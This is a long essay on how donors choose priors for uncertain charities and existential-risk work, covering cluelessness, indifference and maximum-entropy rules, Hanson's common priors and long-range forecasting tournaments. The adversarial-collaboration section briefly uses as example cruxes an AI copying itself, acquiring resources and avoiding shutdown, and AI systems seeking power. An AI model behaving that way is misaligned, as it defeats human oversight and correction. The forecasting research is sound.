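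Under what the preprint calls strong cluelessness, we know nothing about whether the distant future is good or bad. If we give each possibility a probability of 50% and spread the values symmetrically around zero, the expected value of the future falls from 10^28 or more to zero. Preventing extinction is then worth only the lives of the people who would have died in the catastrophe. On Kaas's figures, the asteroid survey saved those lives at $10,000 each, ten times the cost of saving a life through aid. The research group's gift would save about eight people. Reducing existential risk would still save more lives per dollar than the nets only on something like Salamon's estimate for AI.

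Very little knowledge is enough to change this result. If good and bad futures are equally large and 10^16 lives are at stake, the research group matches the nets when the chance of a good future is 50.005%. Bad forecasts are weak evidence that we know less than this, because someone who fails to predict events can still expect people to steer towards what they value. The preprint's weaker form of cluelessness allows for some knowledge. The answer then also depends on the expected population, because a smaller tilt towards good futures is enough when the population is larger.

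Chappell goes further and argues that cluelessness doesn't affect the decision. If someone gives some weight to a view on which we know nothing, and some to a view on which education, good government and avoiding nuclear war probably help, the first view adds nothing for or against any option, so the decision depends only on the second.

A commenter objected that this works only for someone with exact probabilities. Suppose a donor can say only that the chance of a good future is between 40% and 60%. Within that range, the gift may be enormously good or enormously bad. A further reason for optimism might move the range to between 41% and 61%, but that still includes 50%, so the donor still can't say whether the group is better or worse than the nets. Whether probabilities should ever be ranges is a question about rationality, which widening an ordinary prior doesn't answer.

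The gift can also do harm by raising the risk it was meant to reduce. Thorstad reports that Ord thinks research on deflecting asteroids would be a mistake, because someone could use the same technology to send an asteroid towards Earth, which is more likely than one hitting naturally. Karnofsky similarly criticised MIRI's approach to AI as unnecessarily dangerous.

### Improving the future instead of preserving it

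Bostrom proposed that people who want to do the most impartial good should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues against this rule by splitting an action's value into two parts. The existential impact is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the average value of the future if we do avoid it. The trajectory impact is the change in that average value, multiplied by the new probability of avoiding catastrophe.

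In the paper's example, a world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from engineered diseases, but would also make every future age 5% worse by entrenching authoritarian control. Its existential impact is +1% of the value of the future, and its trajectory impact is −5%. Bostrom's rule still favours the government, because the rule is based only on existential risk.

The rule of prioritising existential risk reduction works if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because then little can be gained except by moving from the first group to the second. A wide prior over the value of the future doesn't imply this split. Most of the variation in value may be between extinction and survival, or it may be among the futures in which humanity survives. In the second case, the wide prior favours improving those futures.

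Forethought considers three reasons for expecting only two kinds of future. One is that any decent civilisation will eventually discover what is best and do it. But a permanent dictator might not care what is best, or might avoid hearing the arguments.

Another argument for reducing existential risk is that value may have a ceiling that most surviving civilisations would reach. But there is probably no matching limit on how bad suffering can be. If a happy solar system is already near the ceiling and there are 10^22 reachable star systems, even a probability slightly above one in 10^22 of filling them with misery could make the expected value of survival negative.

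The remaining reason is the claim that value has a heavy tail across possible uses of resources. If the best use produces over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use, every future that misses it is nearly worthless by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* finds the evidence mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But the senses respond roughly to the logarithm of a stimulus, which suggests thinner tails. The paper points out that a heavy tail isn't enough by itself, since the answer depends on how heavy it is and where it stops.

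Even if the prior has an extreme tail, different groups may divide the universe between them. If one group uses its share in the best possible way and the others waste theirs, the value of the future can fall anywhere between nothing and the maximum, depending on the size of that group's share. A small increase in that share would then be a valuable trajectory change.

These gains also have to last. Forethought thinks they could, because an advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely and star systems may be easy to defend once settled. It considers such a lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction, but this judgement is about unprecedented events and is as uncertain as the time of perils hypothesis.

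Improvements to the future end when humanity does, so Thorstad's models apply to them as well. If risk stays at 20% per century, making every later century 1% better is worth 0.04 centuries, compared with 0.01 for removing 1% of this century's risk. If risk stays at 0.1%, the improvement is worth ten centuries and the risk reduction is still worth 0.01. When risk is that low, improving the future is therefore better than reducing the risk, unless it costs about a thousand times as much. It may well cost that much, since a permanent change to all of later history sounds very hard to achieve.

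### Combinations of width, persistence and sign

For the donor's two gifts, we can put most of these doubts into one calculation. Let p be the probability that the group's estimate of its influence is right, T the number of centuries that survival is worth, and s the chance that the future is good minus the chance that it is equally bad. With ten billion lives a century, the research group is worth 10pTs lives. The nets are worth 1,000 + 0.01Ts lives if they have the invented one-in-a-trillion ripple effect. (This leaves out the few present lives that the research group would save.)

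| p | T | s | Research group | Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% | 50 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 100% | 8,000 | 1,080 |
| 1% | 1 million | 100% | 100,000 | 11,000 |
| 1% | 1 million | 1% | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 100% | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.01% | 10^20 | 100% | 10^17 | 10^18 |
| 100% | 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The first row assumes Thorstad's constant 20% risk, where even certainty that the group is right isn't enough. With the 8,000 centuries implied by a 1% chance of a short time of perils, as in the second row, a 10% chance that the group is right is enough. In the fourth row, doubt about whether the future's value is positive or negative cancels the group's advantage in the third.

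The fifth and sixth rows differ only in the size of the future. Making the future 100 trillion times longer doesn't help the research group, because the nets gain in the same proportion. A wider prior over what charities can achieve helps the group by raising p. So a wide prior supports the group if it leaves p above one in 1,000, pTs is comfortably above 100, and no gift aimed at improving the future offers more for the same money. With the smaller ripple effect that Kaas calculated, p could be thousands of times lower and the prior would still support the group, if T is large enough to make up for it.

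## Whether reasoning alone can fix the width

The choice between the donor's two gifts now depends largely on p, the probability that the research group's estimate is right. Some people try to settle p, or the width of the prior behind it, by reasoning without new data. Several arguments of this kind exclude extreme priors. The arguments that pick out one width rely on a further assumption, which needs its own defence.

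### Absurd consequences

Karnofsky tested priors partly by the decisions they lead to. In GiveWell's August 2011 post, he wrote that he had more confidence in his intuitions than in the model he had built to explain them. Besides Pascal's mugging, he considered a case in which someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. Anyone who takes the guess literally would let the child drown. Karnofsky thought a stronger prior would fix such problems, though too strong a prior would lead people to ignore new evidence.

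The judgement that the drowning child comes first limits the width of the prior only for someone who already knows the median and the size of the error in the guess. Suppose that $1,000 of medical research typically saves 0.1 lives, and that the guess has an error of one power of ten. If the prior is log-normal with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, the research saves 0.3 lives on average, so the child comes first. If the standard deviation is one power of ten, the research saves 1.7 lives on average and comes first. But if the typical figure is 0.01 lives, the wider prior gives an average of 0.5, and the child comes first again. Most people would also save the child for reasons unrelated to the expected number of lives.

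The mugging is a test of the prior's tail. A donor who maximises expected lives and still wants to refuse every mugger has to reject power laws with an alpha of 1 or less. Alphas of 1.01 and 2 are both still acceptable, although they give extraordinary outcomes very different weight.

Kaas objected that a probability has to come from a model of the world, not from the decisions it leads to. The obligation to pay follows from a prior, a set of values and a decision rule together, so any of the three could be wrong. Karnofsky considered the alternatives in a comment on *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. He thought a mugger could get round all of them except a bounded utility function by changing the story, and he rejected the bound too. He believed we should pay $100 for a 1/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, provided the calculation is well supported.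 A bound would forbid that once N is large enough. This is a fair objection to bounds, but it relies on another intuition about a gamble nobody has ever faced.

Another commenter on the essay gave a reason to refuse the mugger that doesn't require a narrow prior. The mugger claims that vast payoffs are possible and that paying him is a better way to get them than any other use of the money. Ordinary evidence easily refutes the second claim, even though it can't refute the first. A donor can therefore have a very wide prior over what is possible and still refuse to pay. The same commenter doubted that our intuitions track such stakes at all, because they come from rewards on the scale of a chocolate bar, and nobody who saves a thousand lives feels a billion times better than they would after eating one.

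We could also treat the sense of absurdity as fallible evidence. Suppose a donor starts with even odds between standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, and has intuitions that favour the narrow prior by 99 to 1. The wide prior then has a probability of 1%. In the earlier example, with an estimate of one million and a prior median of 1, that 1% raised the posterior mean from 4 to about 10,000. Intuitions would have to be far more reliable than this to make the wide prior irrelevant.

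Karnofsky's own wording suggests a more modest use of absurdity. He wrote that when an argument has consequences that defy common sense, this may indicate that those consequences lie well outside his prior. On that reading, he is using absurdity to find out what his prior already was, rather than choosing a prior to suit his decisions.

### Imagined evidence

In 1950, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a more exact way to find out, the "device of imaginary results". We imagine the evidence that would just bring us to even odds, then run Bayes' theorem backwards to find the odds we started with. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, explain the method with Good's example of extrasensory perception. Someone tries to guess random digits from 0 to 9. If the guesser has the power, every guess is right, while the probability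 of getting n right in a row by luck is one in 10^n. Anyone who would think the power more likely than luck after 20 right guesses must have started with odds above one in 10^20.

Kaas used the same idea. He imagined a magical coin that always lands heads if humanity could lose an astronomically valuable future and we can prevent that loss. Otherwise, the coin is fair. He argued that if dozens of heads in a row would start to change your mind, your prior can't be small enough to cancel the stakes.

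In Karnofsky's first model, the estimate of 10 lay ten standard deviations above the prior's mean of 0. The prior's density at 10 is e^(−10²/2), or e^−50, times its density at 0. That is about 2 × 10^−22, which Kaas thought might as well be zero. Each head doubles the odds, and e^50 is about 2^72, so it would take 72 heads in a row to make a value of 10 as credible as a value of 0. (To reach even odds that the value is anywhere above 10, it would take about 77.)

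In the donor's case, an imaginary coin always lands heads if the research group's calculation is right. The table shows what the donor's answer implies about the value of the gift, which must exceed the 1,000 lives the nets save directly.

| Heads needed to reach even odds | Probability now | Lives, if 10^16 are at stake | Lives, if 10^30 are at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 9,800 | 10^18 |
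| 14 | 1 in 16,000 | 610 | 6 × 10^16 |
| 36 | 1 in 69 billion | 0.0001 | 15 billion |
| 60 | 1 in 10^18 | almost 0 | 870 |
| 72 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 | almost 0 | 0.2 |

Kaas's "dozens" of heads therefore establish less than he suggested. A donor who would need three dozen heads is far too sceptical to support the group if 10^16 lives are at stake, and his argument works against that donor only if the future is enormously larger. If the nets have the one-in-a-trillion ripple effect assumed earlier, even a donor who would need only ten heads should buy nets, however large the future is.

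The coin also measures the donor's current probability, because Kaas added it to the evidence people already have. To recover the prior, the donor has to remove the effect of the group's calculation.

Good's device is hard to use well. In a LessWrong post, *I need help*, a reader tried it on the existence of Julius Caesar. The reader imagined finding that Caesar's crypt was missing, but then had to guess how often that happens to real rulers. After looking up other monarchs whose bodies are missing, the reader settled on about 2 in 350. Kaas's coin avoids this problem because we know exactly how much evidence each head provides.

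The coin thought experiment doesn't avoid a problem that a commenter on the post raised: people tend to neglect how improbable a hypothesis was to begin with, so they may imagine changing their minds too soon. Someone who says 20 heads would change their mind, when the right answer is 30, overstates the prior a thousandfold. With a real coin, we would also suspect a trick. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the coin has two heads, then after 20 heads in a row a two-headed coin is about as likely as a fair one. Kaas assumed such possibilities away, so we have to guess how we would react in a situation unlike any we have been in.

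Held and colleagues use the same backward reasoning to find how sceptical a prior has to be to overturn a result. We can do this for the width of the donor's prior. The estimate is again one million, with an error of two powers of ten, and a well-tested alternative is worth 100. If the prior's median is 1, the alternative is better only when the prior's standard deviation is below 0.96 powers of ten. If the prior's mean is 1, the critical value is 1.41. Sceptics therefore have to defend a width below the critical value, and enthusiasts a width above it. The spreads in 80,000 Hours' collections, from 0.6 to 1.0, are mostly below both critical values, but they describe measurable programmes.

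Some statisticians object that reasoning backwards lets people cheat by choosing the prior that gives the conclusion they want. Kaas makes much the same complaint about Karnofsky. Held and colleagues reply that the calculation is only the first half of the method. The second half is checking whether the prior it produces is plausible given what we already know.

*Synthetic Priors* (2026) restates Good's idea as a question of how many imaginary observations would justify a prior. BeerAdvocate used ten average reviews. If one estimate of a charity has an error of two orders of magnitude, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude is equivalent to 16 such estimates averaging to the prior's median. A standard deviation of 1 is equivalent to four, and a standard deviation of 2 to one. This shows how much knowledge a narrow prior presupposes, but not which width is right for the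 donor.

### Tiny priors and open minds

Kaas complained that no evidence could convince someone with Karnofsky's prior that an enormous future was at stake. Karnofsky replied with the example of a random number between 1 and 10^100. Suppose the person announcing the number tells the truth 90% of the time and otherwise names a number at random. The announcement is then about 9 × 10^100 times more likely if that number came up than if it didn't, so the listener's probability for that number rises from one in 10^100 to 90%. Beckstead added that newspaper readers do something similar every day, when they come to believe detailed stories that they would have thought extremely improbable before.

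The reply shows that someone can assign a tiny probability without being closed-minded, but not that a tiny probability for enormous impact is reasonable. The listener gives each number a tiny probability because there are 10^100 equally likely numbers, and is certain that one of them will come up. A narrow prior over impact gives a tiny probability to all values above some threshold combined, and no such symmetry supports that.

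Karnofsky also pointed out that for any probability, however small, some impact is so large that its prior probability is smaller. This is true of any distribution over finite values, so we can't use it to work out how large that impact has to be.

He distinguished a low probability from high confidence that a claim is wrong, and the distinction can be made exact with imaginary observations. Suppose one donor's prior for projects like the research group's is equivalent to having seen 10,000 attempts with one success, and another's to having seen a single attempt with a ten-thousandth of a success. Both give the next project a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. After one real success, the first donor raises that to about one in 5,000 and the second to about 50%. The second donor is far more open to evidence, but both should make the same choice before they see any.

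### Rules for ignorance

The oldest rule for choosing a prior without data is the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. Skillful Reasoning's *The Problem of the Priors* notes that this rule gives contradictory results when we list the possibilities in different ways, and that nobody has found a generally accepted solution.

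The contradiction matters a great deal here. Suppose the donor knows only that the gift's chance of preventing extinction lies between one in 10^15 and one in ten million. A prior uniform over that chance isn't uniform over its logarithm, or over the average number of such gifts needed to prevent one extinction. The table gives the results with 10^16 lives at stake.

| Uniform over | Probability that the chance is at least one in a billion | Expected lives saved |
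|---|---|---|
| Chance of preventing extinction | 99% | 500 million |
| Logarithm of that chance | 25% | 54 million |
| Number of gifts needed | 1 in a million | 180 |

The research group is far better than the nets on the first two scales but worse on the last, although the donor has claimed exactly the same ignorance each time. None of the scales is unusual. Charity evaluators quote both lives saved per dollar and dollars per life saved.

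Four philosophers tried to give indifference a firmer basis by deriving it from the Principal Principle, the rule that our probabilities should match the objective chances we know about. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) disputes the derivation. Even if the derivation were valid, the donor would still need to know which possibilities to treat alike.

Harold Jeffreys found a rule that gives equivalent priors on every scale by starting from an experiment that could measure the unknown quantity. But different experiments lead to different priors. For small chances of success p, an analyst who plans a fixed number of trials gets a density proportional to p^(−1/2), while one who plans to continue until the first success gets a density proportional to 1/p. Nobody is going to run either experiment on human extinction, yet within the limits above, the gift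 is worth 330 million lives under the first prior and 54 million under the second.

When the unknown quantity is a standard deviation s, Jeffreys's rule gives a prior proportional to 1/s, which is one of the priors Weitzman used. For a log-normal prior over charities, this choice led to an infinite expected number of lives. So the rule determines which prior represents ignorance about the width, but the donor can't use the result.

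The physicist Edwin Jaynes championed another rule, maximum entropy. American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* (2004) describes it as choosing the distribution that leaves us most uncertain among all those that agree with what we know. Suppose the donor knows that every charity saves at least 10 lives per $1 million, and that the average is 30. On the ordinary scale, the rule gives an exponential distribution, and the chance that a charity saves more than 100,000 lives per $1 million is about one in 10^2,171.

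Suppose the donor knows the average logarithm instead of the average. The rule then gives a power law. With the average logarithm from Kaas's example, the rule gives exactly his prior, which has an alpha of 1.5. The mean is still 30 lives, but the chance of saving more than 100,000 is one in a million. Nearly all of the difference between a sceptic and an enthusiast can therefore come from which average they use.

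A commenter on *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* questioned an earlier step, the assumption that the expected value of the next observation must equal the average of past ones. With a heavy tail, the two can differ greatly, because the rare results that supply much of the true average may not have happened yet.

Solomonoff's prior, which favours hypotheses with short computer programs, comes closest to settling every probability in advance. But the probabilities it assigns still depend on the programming language. If a hypothesis needs 100 more bits in one language than in another, its probability is about 10^30 times lower in the first language. The prior's tail is also too heavy for expected values to exist when utility is unbounded.

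### Whether two people can both be right

Karnofsky and Kaas read each other's arguments and still disagreed. *Impermissive Bayesianism* defines Evidential Uniqueness as the view that, for any body of evidence, there is one state of belief that everyone with that evidence should be in. On this view, people with the same evidence can't reasonably disagree. Permissive Bayesians deny Evidential Uniqueness.

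If Uniqueness is true, there is a correct width for any given evidence, but that doesn't help anyone find it. If permissivism is true, a range of widths may be reasonable, but the range can still have limits. Skillful Reasoning takes an intermediate view of this kind. It holds that a reasonable starting point must do more than obey the laws of probability, but that philosophers probably won't find strict rules for what else it must do.

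In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Robin Hanson considers how people came to have their priors, which lets him challenge people who disagree without deciding who is right. Suppose a coin toss had given one donor a prior of 1% that the research group's calculation is right, and another a prior of one in 10^15. Hanson introduces a "pre-prior", which covers both what the world is like and which priors people will receive. He requires that when someone updates a pre-prior on having received a certain prior, the result should be that prior.

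But the toss has nothing to do with the research group, so learning how it landed can't change the probability that the calculation is right. The updated probability must be the same either way. It can't be both 1% and one in 10^15, so at least one donor breaks Hanson's rule by keeping the prior they received.

To keep different priors under this rule, each donor has to believe that their own prior came from a process that tracks the truth, and that the other donor's prior tracks the truth only as far as it resembles their own. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson summarises this as believing that "my prior had special origins". Genes don't provide such an origin. If siblings inherit optimism at random, neither got it because optimism was more appropriate in their case.

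*Are Disagreements Honest?* reviews results showing that people who care only about the truth and share a prior shouldn't knowingly disagree. If Hanson is right that we should usually share a prior, most persistent disagreements involve a mistake.

The researcher Wei Dai objected with the example of a robot whose programmer tosses a coin to decide whether it will expect coins to land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The robot obeys all the laws of probability and has no reason of its own to change its expectation, even when it learns about the toss. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot, but also with Dai that Hanson says too little about how to repair it. Hanson replied in the comments that he was offering one constraint, and that a complete procedure for becoming rational was too much to expect.

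That gap is serious for the width of a prior. The obvious repair is to average the two probabilities, but the result depends on which average is used. If 10^16 lives are at stake, the ordinary average of 1% and one in 10^15 is 0.5%, which makes the gift worth 50,000 lives. The geometric average is about three in a billion, which makes it worth 0.03 lives. Hanson's condition doesn't favour either average.

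Hanson's argument also applies only to differences that don't come from information. Karnofsky's years of checking cost-effectiveness estimates are evidence, even if he can't pass all of it on, and other people can treat his scepticism as a clue to it. But the argument does rule out defending a width with nothing more than "that's just my prior". A sceptic who has always been a sceptic, and an enthusiast whose friends all work on existential risk, each need some reason to think that their background improved their judgement.

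### A set of priors

A donor who can't choose one prior might keep several. Suppose the set contains every log-normal prior with a median of 1 and a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2 powers of ten. With the estimate of one million, the posterior means range from 4 to 200,000. The well-tested charity worth 100 is better under some of these priors and worse under others.

The donor then needs a decision rule. One cautious rule judges each option by its worst result across the set, which favours the well-tested charity by 100 to 4. Under this rule, the narrowest prior in effect determines the choice. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best on at least one prior, which here means both gifts. Using a set of priors instead of one therefore replaces the dispute about width with a dispute about which rule to use.

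A set of priors is more useful for calculating how much evidence would end the disagreement. If seven independent estimates all came out at one million, each with an error of two powers of ten, they would raise even the narrowest prior's answer to about 106, and every prior in the set would then favour the uncertain charity. If the set also included a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take 199 estimates. With no lower limit on the width, no finite number would be enough, so the donor still has to say how narrow a prior can reasonably be.

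## What evidence could change a prior

In the last example, after seven independent estimates of one million, the uncertain charity came out ahead under every prior in the set. People with very different priors often end up agreeing after looking at the same data, because the data eventually outweigh the priors.

### How shared data bring priors together

Suppose two donors disagree about how often research groups get a government to adopt one of their proposals. The first reasons as if one of ten past groups had succeeded, and the second as if one of 1,000 had, so their estimates start at 10% and 0.1%. If they then follow 100 real groups and five succeed, the estimates become 5.5% and 0.55%, still a factor of ten apart. If they instead follow 10,000 groups and 500 succeed, the estimates become 5.0% and 4.6%, so the donors nearly agree.

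David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states it for two people who watch the same endless series of observations, each with a prior over every way the series could go. If the first person gives zero probability to every event that the second does, the first can be certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. If they give zero probability to exactly the same events, both can be certain of this.

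This condition is stricter than it looks, because it covers claims about the whole endless series. Imagine one donor who is certain that exactly 5% of groups succeed in the long run, and another who is certain that it is 6%. Neither rules out any finite record of successes and failures, but each gives zero probability to the other's long-run rate, and they will disagree forever. (*Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that a weaker kind of agreement, about the near future and at almost all times, can survive without the condition.)

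The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes, and it covers only predictions about things both people will go on to observe, so it helps little with the far future. For example, one hypothesis is Thorstad's constant 20% risk of extinction per century. Another is a time of perils, in which the risk per century is 20% for two centuries and then falls to one in a million. Both give the same chance of surviving the first two centuries, so surviving them wouldn't change the odds between the hypotheses. Each further century of survival would multiply the odds on the time of perils by 1.25. Raising the odds tenfold would take eleven further centuries, or about 1,300 years including the first two.

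People can learn faster than this from near misses, or from watching how well governments control new weapons. But then they have to agree on what a near miss in this century implies about the risk in the next thousand centuries, and their priors differ on that. Nobody has a test like Kaas's coin, which would settle the question quickly because it lands heads every time if the stakes are real.

### Forecasts over decades

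Researchers have therefore studied forecasts that are long by ordinary standards, from a few years to a few decades. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked at past forecasts of ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, and the information needed to score a precise one can be hard to find. In the talk *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, Tarsney found it very hard to come up with accurate, nontrivial predictions over more than a century.

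One small study did much better because its forecasters gave numerical probabilities. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose these subjects because change is slow but not negligible. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

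The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. The specialists also beat a rule that predicted the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known beforehand. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and error grew 2.5 times as fast with the time horizon. How quickly forecasts become less accurate over longer horizons seems to depend on the subject.

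Tetlock's earlier work, which *Axiological Cluelessness* uses, found that forecasting accuracy fell over five years. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the work contained no data on whether forecasting is futile beyond that, so the paper's use of it needs correcting.

The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round small probabilities down, so 65% of all the answers were zero. A zero could mean a 4% chance or one in a trillion. The people who disagree about the research group disagree about probabilities in that range, and the study doesn't show which of them are any good at judging such probabilities.

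Economic data give a more direct test of width. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West (2026) tested six statistical models on 136 series of annual data, covering ten economic variables in up to 18 countries. They found that forecasts can be well calibrated up to 25 years ahead but not 50. A well-calibrated forecast gives ranges of the right width, so its 80% ranges contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Economists can therefore use past data to decide how wide a prior should be for the next 25 years, but not for the next 50, at least with these models.

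### How error grows with time

A donor also needs to know how well people can forecast the effects of a programme, which is harder than forecasting the state of the world. *Forecasting Social Science*, by DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), compares predictions with results across 100 research projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Knowing the field didn't make people more accurate, and those who were more confident were less accurate. Karnofsky was right to expect optimism, but the forecasts are still informative, so a prior that left no room for them to change the estimate would be too narrow.

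In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* (2023), the economist David Rhys Bernard measured how forecast error grows with the time horizon. He used eight randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants and deworming, with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. He predicted each programme's later effects from its early results with a statistical model, then compared the predictions with the actual results. He could compare several forecasts of the same result, made different lengths of time ahead. This avoids a common problem in forecasting studies, where people may attempt long-range forecasts only on easy questions.

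The error grew slowly. With effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome, the squared error rose by about 0.0009 a year, and the data were also compatible with no growth at all. (An earlier paper of his, *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, had found that the method worked well over five years in one Colombian programme but poorly over ten, because it had fewer variables to predict from.)

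Bernard then put this into the formula for normal priors, in which an estimate's weight is s²/(s² + e²). He took the prior's variance, s², from the spread of true effects in the trials, which was 0.054, and assumed the error variance, e², would keep growing at the same rate forever. The estimate's weight falls to 10% for effects 561 years away and to 1% at 6,168 years. If the growth in error speeds up instead, the weight falls to 10% at 68 years, and if it slows down, at 13,276 years. He described the extrapolation from 20 years of data as heroic.

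Bernard's more important assumption is that the prior has the same variance for effects in the year 5,000 as for effects next year. Suppose the forecast is one unit of benefit a year for a million years. With his central figures, adjusting each year's benefit separately reduces the total from a million units to about 600. If the prior's variance instead grows each year by as much as the error's does, the estimate always gets at least half of the weight, and the total is at least 500,000 units.

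Bernard acknowledged that the variance of the prior probably grows with time. The trials measure only the other half of the ratio, over 20 years, and the answer for a million years depends mostly on the prior's variance. Longer follow-ups could usefully show whether the true effects of programmes spread out or die away over a few decades, but not what they do over millennia.

He also asked people to predict the results of long-running trials. He reported on Manifund, a website for funding projects, that experienced forecasters did better than academics, though this depended on how he measured accuracy. Neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks.

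### The existential risk tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about human extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading others.

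According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The medians for extinction caused by AI were proportionally further apart, at 3% and 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

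By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than the public, but the typical individual didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts.

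Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and here the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50.

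Someone might be tempted to treat the Olympiad result as evidence for the experts' view of extinction, because the result was almost four times as likely on their forecast as on the superforecasters'. A person who had given ten to one odds that the superforecasters understood AI better could lower those odds to less than three to one. Averaging the two groups' estimates of extinction from AI, weighted by the odds, would then raise that person's own estimate from about 0.6% to 1.1%.

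But this only works if forecasts about mathematics and forecasts about extinction come from the same understanding, and there is no sign of that in the scores. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-term risks. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. This is a weak test, because there were only 38 questions over three years and several concerned the same trends in AI. The next batch of questions will resolve in 2030.

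### The adversarial collaboration

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the arguments about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in April and May 2023 for which the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics' reading included a series of essays by Karnofsky, who by then was arguing that this could be humanity's most important century. Members of the two groups met in pairs every two weeks and had to summarise each other's views.

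A sceptical group and a concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said the reason was how governments and the public had reacted to AI. News seems to have changed people's forecasts at least as much as argument did.

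Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle, because each group could state the other's arguments well. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars about similar projects in their own fields. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, and another 41% said it was complicated. So exchanges like this may normally move people only a little.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that will be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. A good crux concerns an event that is both informative and likely enough to matter. In one example, a person starts with a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, the person would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, they would lower it to about 16%. This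 is a fairly strong crux by the project's measures.

One of the best of about 250 proposed questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments, would respond to a demonstration, and the concerned group would be reassured if years of progress went by without one. But the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

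Most other cruxes would have changed the views of only one side. The concerned group would have learned most from progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics would have learned most from new lethal technologies or from AI systems harmfully seeking power. Faster economic growth in the United States, which people often bring up in these debates, would not have changed either side's views much.

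Rosenberg and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the sceptics expected their probabilities to change so little. Someone's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A person at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher. Similarly, a donor who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the research group's calculation is right can give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance to ever finding evidence that raises that probability to 1%. Even a donor who is willing to learn should therefore expect to keep a very narrow prior for life.

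The groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40% to a broad set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. They differed mainly about timing, which explains part of their apparent disagreement over how extreme the future could be. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

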